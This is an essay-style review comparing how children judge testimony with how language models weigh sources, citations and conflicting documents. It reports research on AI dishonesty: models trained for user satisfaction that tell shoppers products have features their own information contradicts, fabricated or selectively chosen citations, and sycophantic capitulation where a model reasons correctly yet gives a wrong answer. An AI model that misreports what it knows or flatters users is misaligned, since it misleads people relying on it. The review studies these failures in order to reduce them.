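One example concerns vaccination. Two documents recommend vaccination for everyone, and two describe exceptions such as severe allergies. An answer that everyone should get vaccinated conflicts with the documents that describe exceptions. Adding the exceptions to the answer removes the conflict, because every document then supports at least part of the answer.

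Asking models to acknowledge disagreement had little effect. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 100 reports from conflicting documents, 51.3% of its claims were in conflict. This fell to 50.4% when it was prompted to hedge, and to 50.2% with more detailed rules. The detailed rules made the score worse for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model.

The score itself may partly explain this result, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The sentence "One study found coffee harmful and another found it harmless" fairly presents a disagreement, but the method can split it into two claims and count both as conflicts. A model that carefully attributes each view to its source could therefore score worse than one that blends the views into a vague sentence.

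Telling a model which of its claims conflicted and asking it to answer again improved its answers on TruthfulQA. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when a prompt only asked it to be careful with the evidence. Three other models gained between 1 and 2.4 percentage points over ordinary retrieval.

The feedback can also make a right answer wrong. One model correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. It changed its answer after the feedback because several official-looking pages said that chewing was illegal too. The score gives every document equal weight, so it doesn't show whether good sources disagree or several bad sources contradict a good one. Adding a judgement of each document's trustworthiness barely helped, raising one model's accuracy from 85.0% to 85.2%.

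### Better answers, or easier checking?

Searching often makes a model's answers more accurate, but citing the sources it finds may add little. In Amani's controlled tests, a judging model rated answers for factual accuracy on a scale up to 5. On questions where the models chose to search, GPT-5.3's answers averaged 3.50 with search and 2.81 without it. Grok and DeepSeek also improved with search, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse (3.29 with search, 3.41 without).

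In the ChatGPT data, claims supported by the citation beside them scored 3.47, claims supported by pages the model found but didn't cite scored 3.33, and claims without any support scored 2.84. Most of the difference is therefore associated with having a supporting page, whether or not the model cites it. This difference may exaggerate the benefit of the page, since well-known facts are easier both to get right and to find support for.

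The models trained to name their training documents also gave somewhat better answers. Khalifa's model got 88.8% right with identifiers after every sentence and 80.9% without them. But when the researchers replaced the surname identifiers with random numbers, it got 95.9% right while naming the correct document less often, so better attribution can't explain that improvement. Huang's extra training text raised accuracy on questions about the invented documents from 24.8% to 31.9%, but it also gave the model more practice with the facts.

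There is less evidence on calibration. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put 303 questions to nine public search and research systems. The cited source supported the statement for 79% of citations in GPT-5's research mode and 31% in its ordinary search mode. On debate questions, however, the share of answers that were both one-sided and highly confident was almost the same, at 15% and 16%, so much better citations apparently did little to reduce overconfidence. The model that judged whether sources supported statements agreed only moderately with people, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap in citation support.

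Khan and Bhuyan's results give no sign that models that decline more questions also cite more faithfully. On QAMPARI, Search-R1 answered "I don't know" to 52% of questions, compared with 37% for the original model, yet its citations moved slightly more often. All the models were told to cite, so the experiment can't show whether citing makes a model more willing to decline. To find out, researchers could give a model the same documents and questions with and without an instruction to cite, and compare its accuracy, stated confidence and refusals.

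Citations make errors easier to find if someone opens the cited pages. An unsupported claim is more likely to be wrong, and a reader who checks the source will notice that the support is missing. But a working link to a relevant page may persuade readers that they don't need to check it.

### A good citation on a misleading answer

A true answer can come with a bad citation. GPT-4.1 scored 93% for accuracy on Huang's questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations named the paper that the question came from. Some may have named other papers that supported the answer. When a model makes up a reference, the citation is untruthful even if the answer is right. It is also dishonest if the model internally represents that it has no source but gives one because the user asked.

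A misleading answer can have accurate citations. GPT-5's research mode had the most accurate citations in the *DeepTRACE* audit, but 55% of its answers to debate questions gave only one side. Many of these questions were leading, such as one asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels. A model can find real sources for whichever side the user seems to favour.

Suppose a model has read one small trial in which a drug worked and four better trials in which it didn't. It can write that a trial found the drug effective, cite that trial correctly and leave out the others. The sentence would pass every citation check described here but lead the reader to believe something the model may represent as false. To catch this, an audit would have to compare the answer with the documents the model left out, as *ConflictScore* does, and separately find out what the model believes,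 as *The MASK Benchmark* does.

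## Where does the comparison between children and models fail?

The argument from children to language models has four premises:

1. Children become good judges of testimony.
2. They do this by using informants' track records, by noticing whether informants who agree are independent, and by checking claims themselves.
3. Language models lack these abilities or use them poorly.
4. Giving models these abilities would make them more truthful.

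All four are partly true. But even if they were wholly true, it wouldn't follow that the models would become more honest. That conclusion also requires that a model which judges its sources better will report its judgements faithfully, and there is good evidence against this.

### How well do children judge?

Three-year-olds keep believing a lone speaker who has misled them several times, and five-year-olds often prefer informants who copied each other. Just joining a group can make children's judgement worse. In the first of three studies in *Group membership biases children's evaluation of evidence* (Confer, Champ and colleagues, 2025), 78 children aged four to six had to work out whether ten boxes held more elephants or more lions. Some children first joined one of two groups that disagreed about the answer, while the others only heard about the groups. The children could open one box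 at a time, waiting 30 seconds between boxes. The early boxes held mostly elephants, which fitted the belief of the child's own group, but there were six lions and four elephants in all.

Children who had joined a group opened about four boxes, and about a quarter of these children got the answer right. Those who hadn't joined opened about six, and more than half got it right. In another of the studies, every child saw two boxes that contradicted what she believed. This moved children outside the groups by 4.2 points on a nine-point scale, and group members by only 2.2.

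Adults aren't a very good standard either. They often fail to discount repetition, and Confer and colleagues cite research in which adults seek out information that supports their own group.

The first premise holds if "good" means better than a learner who believes everyone equally. Four-year-olds meet that standard when two speakers disagree. But Dore, Lillard and Jaswal (2014), in *Anthropologist in the Crib?*, call for research on whether success in such tasks is associated with critical thinking in real life. Developers can take ideas from how children decide whom to trust, but a model that matched children exactly would be a poor judge of evidence.

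### Trust between people who know each other

Most of what a young child is told comes from a few people she will know for years. If a mother makes ten claims a day that her daughter can check, after two years the girl has more than 7,000 claims by which to judge her mother's reliability. A language model is trained on documents by millions of authors, most of them unnamed, in shuffled order. The training data may include only one forum post by a given author, and a correction may appear long before the mistake it corrects.

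A model can partly get around this by learning about kinds of source instead of individuals, as Krasheninnikov's models did with tags. Accountability is harder to replace. A mother who misleads her daughter has to live with her afterwards, but an anonymous author who plants a false page for models to find has little to lose. This difference matters a lot if Sperber is right that wary listeners keep speakers honest.

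Children also trust people for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, such as familiarity or strength. *Anthropologist in the Crib?* reviews a book by the psychologist Paul Harris, who compares children to anthropologists learning the beliefs of the community they live in. This comparison would explain how sensible children come to believe in Santa Claus. *Trusting others* (2017) similarly argues that researchers have treated trust too much as an inference from evidence and neglected the interpersonal reasons for it.

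An experiment by Haun and Tomasello, in *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children*, shows how often peer pressure can make children say something they don't think. Groups of four-year-olds sat in booths with picture books and judged by size whether an animal was the daddy, the mummy or the baby of its family. Three of the books were the same, but the fourth differed on some pages, so the child who had it heard three classmates agree on an answer that was plainly wrong for her picture. The 18 children with the odd book went along with the others 31.5% of the time when they had to answer aloud, but only 9.3% of the time when they could point silently so that only the experimenter saw.

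Adults also conform. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2019 repetition of the classic adult experiment in which 59% of students conformed at least once. Children stop conforming when something practical depends on the answer. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes a study in which children agreed with adults who picked the wrong line as the longest, but relied on what they saw when they needed the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit.

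So the second premise leaves out a large part of children's trust. A defender can reply that developers need only copy the useful part, since a model gains nothing from sharing its family's mistakes. But the useful part may be hard to separate. The children in the box experiment gathered less evidence as well as repeating their group's belief, and Confer and colleagues can't tell whether they did so to fit in or because they thought their group was reliable.

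### A world to check against

Children can check what people say against the world, and Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, treat this as the central difference between children and language models. They distinguish passing on what others have said, whether or not it is true, from seeking the truth by acting on the world and revising beliefs when the results are surprising. Children do both. Language models, they argue, are a technology for passing things on, like writing or libraries, and nothing in their training is designed to find out what is true.

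In one test, children, adults and language models had to solve problems by using a familiar object in a new way. For example, they had to choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. The ruler goes with compasses but doesn't help, while the teapot's base can be traced. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. GPT-4 chose it 75.9% of the time, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, only 8.9%. When asked only which objects go together, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, close to the children's 88.4%.

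In another set of experiments, a machine lit up when certain blocks, called blickets, were placed on it. Sometimes one block was enough, and sometimes it took a combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks, but language models did not work it out from reading a description of what the children had done and seen.

These results are poor evidence about current models, which are far more capable. Even in 2023, the jump from 8.9% to 75.9% between two models from one company suggested that the tool problems were not a fixed limit for language models. The blicket test was also an unequal comparison, because the children chose their own experiments and the models only read about them.

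The better reply is that many models no longer learn from text alone. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use a browser, a program or another tool. Yiu and colleagues grant that robots and some reinforcement learning systems come closer to seeking the truth. But search results are still testimony, and programs can't settle most factual questions. The order of learning also differs, since infants know something about slopes before they can understand advice about them, while a model has usually absorbed an enormous amount of testimony before it runs its first program.

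Yiu and colleagues go too far when they deny that language models discriminate between true and false representations at all. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gave a model logic problems in which half of the proposed conclusions were invalid. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. But a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations, and was trained only on other kinds of logical structure, rated a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Validity isn't the same as truth, but the model clearly represented a difference that its answers didn't show.

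### Knowing and saying

Selective trust concerns what a learner believes, not whether it reports those beliefs honestly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the example of a referee who relies on a linesman. A referee could be an excellent judge of which linesmen to believe and still announce whatever the home crowd wants to hear.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) produced something very like this referee. They used small Llama models as shop assistants. The buyer could see only prices, while the model had a list of each product's features. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often an eight-billion-parameter model claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the buyer wanted.

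| What the model's information showed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

To find out whether the training had confused the model, they also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and took the probability it gave to each statement as its belief. They then calculated

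index = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|

where *p* is the model's belief that a statement is true, *y* is 1 if it told the buyer so and 0 if it didn't, and *r* is the correlation between them. The index is 0 when claims follow beliefs perfectly and close to 1 when they have nothing to do with each other. (A consistent liar also scores 0, because its claims are the exact reverse of its beliefs, so one has to look at the sign of *r* as well.) After training, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

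Better judgement of sources by the model would not have helped these buyers, because the model had an accurate table and no rival source to weigh it against. The training also nearly doubled the harm to buyers' decisions from true but misleading statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

The models were small and their reward was crude, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems. The measure of belief is also fairly loose. *The MASK Benchmark* counts an answer as a belief only if it is consistent with the model's answers to related questions. Still, only a very large error in the measure could account for a rise from 11.8% to 67.9% in claims that the model's own information contradicted.

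A similar split can appear within a single reply, between a model's reasoning and its answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, had users challenge a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times in a row without new evidence. In one case, the model had correctly said where tonsillar tissue is found, and the user asked only "Are you sure?" The model reached the right answer again in its written reasoning, then gave a different one. When the model first gave in on a general-knowledge question, its reasoning was still right 50.7% of the time. With reasoning switched off, its explanation was right only 12.8% of the time.

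Li and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning creates the gap, but their figures suggest a smaller effect. The model gave in on 30% of questions without reasoning and 12% with it. Cases of right reasoning followed by a wrong answer rose only slightly, from about 4% of questions to 6%, while cases where the explanation also failed fell from about 26% to 6%. Reasoning mostly helped, but better reasoning doesn't fix the cases where the model reasons correctly and still gives a wrong answer.

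Not all flattery is of this kind. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave four recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, questions they could answer correctly, along with a claim that a wrong answer was right. The models followed the claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, and far more often still when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook. Telling the models that only a private grader, rather than the user, would see the answer made little difference. For the preschoolers with the odd picture book, by contrast, most of the conformity disappeared in private.

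Shapira and colleagues therefore see some sycophancy as a mistake about evidence, in which a model gives too much weight to a user's bare assertion. If they are right, better discernment would reduce it. But the private test has a weakness, because in both versions the researchers told the models that only factual correctness would affect their score, which may have removed the incentive to please anyone. Training could also leave a model with a tendency to agree regardless of who is reading.

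Their results suggest that training models out of sycophancy could also make them resist good corrections. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Opus 5 only 21%. When a credible source made the suggestion, Sonnet adopted it 98% of the time and Opus 27%. Half of the suggestions in this test were correct. Prompts against sycophancy also made models less willing to accept good corrections, whereas selective trust requires a model to reject bad suggestions and still accept good ones.

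Models do not always have better answers than the ones they give. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared an internal measure of correctness with the probability a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to its answer being true. The internal measure was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones only on TruthfulQA, where the model confidently repeated popular misconceptions. On three ordinary question sets, the two were about equally good. When the model got those ordinary questions wrong, it probably believed what it said, in whatever sense a model believes things, and better sources would have been the right remedy.

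### Who decides which sources are reliable?

Parents and teachers largely choose a child's informants, and different families choose differently, whereas a developer chooses for everyone who uses its model. Researchers also rely on informants when they test a model's trust in news outlets, because the scores they use come from organisations that rate outlets.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that the company's Claude models should base their confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. They can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. Anthropic adds that it may give Claude more specific guidance on weighing search results, and that it may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them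 widely. It says any such guidance should be explainable by its published principles, but a user who can't see how a model has learned to rank particular sources can't check the ranking for mistakes.

Trusting institutions by default is often sensible, but it also means repeating their errors. Suppose a health agency is right 95% of the time and an independent critic 60%, their errors are unrelated, and they disagree on a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely beforehand. The odds favour the agency by 0.95 × 0.4 to 0.05 × 0.6, or about 13 to 1. A model that always gives the agency's answer will be right in about 93% of these disputes and repeat the agency's error in the rest. If journalists rely on the model, their articles will repeat the error too, and later models may train on those articles as though more people had confirmed it.

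Nobody will find the problem in the agency's track record if the only people checking it defer to the agency. A model that reported 93% confidence and included the critic's objection would at least give someone a reason to look. Honesty about confidence helps with discernment here because it keeps a minority view in circulation long enough for somebody to test it.

### Borrowing the tests

Experiments designed for children are still worth using to test models, despite these objections. Yiu and colleagues point out that developmental psychologists have long known that similar behaviour can have very different causes, and have worked hard to tell those causes apart. For example, comparing children's public and private answers separates belief from politeness. The same comparison was informative about models because the result came out differently for them.

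The tests need some adapting. Yiu and colleagues found that some models cited the researchers' own published articles when asked about blickets, so a well-known experiment needs new objects, new words and preferably a new rule. The results may also need a different interpretation. Researchers could tell a model that it belongs to one of two teams, then let it open the ten boxes. If it stopped early when the first few supported its team, it would be behaving like Confer's preschoolers. But a model has no friendships to protect, so a more likely cause would be that it had learned from human writing how team members tend to argue.
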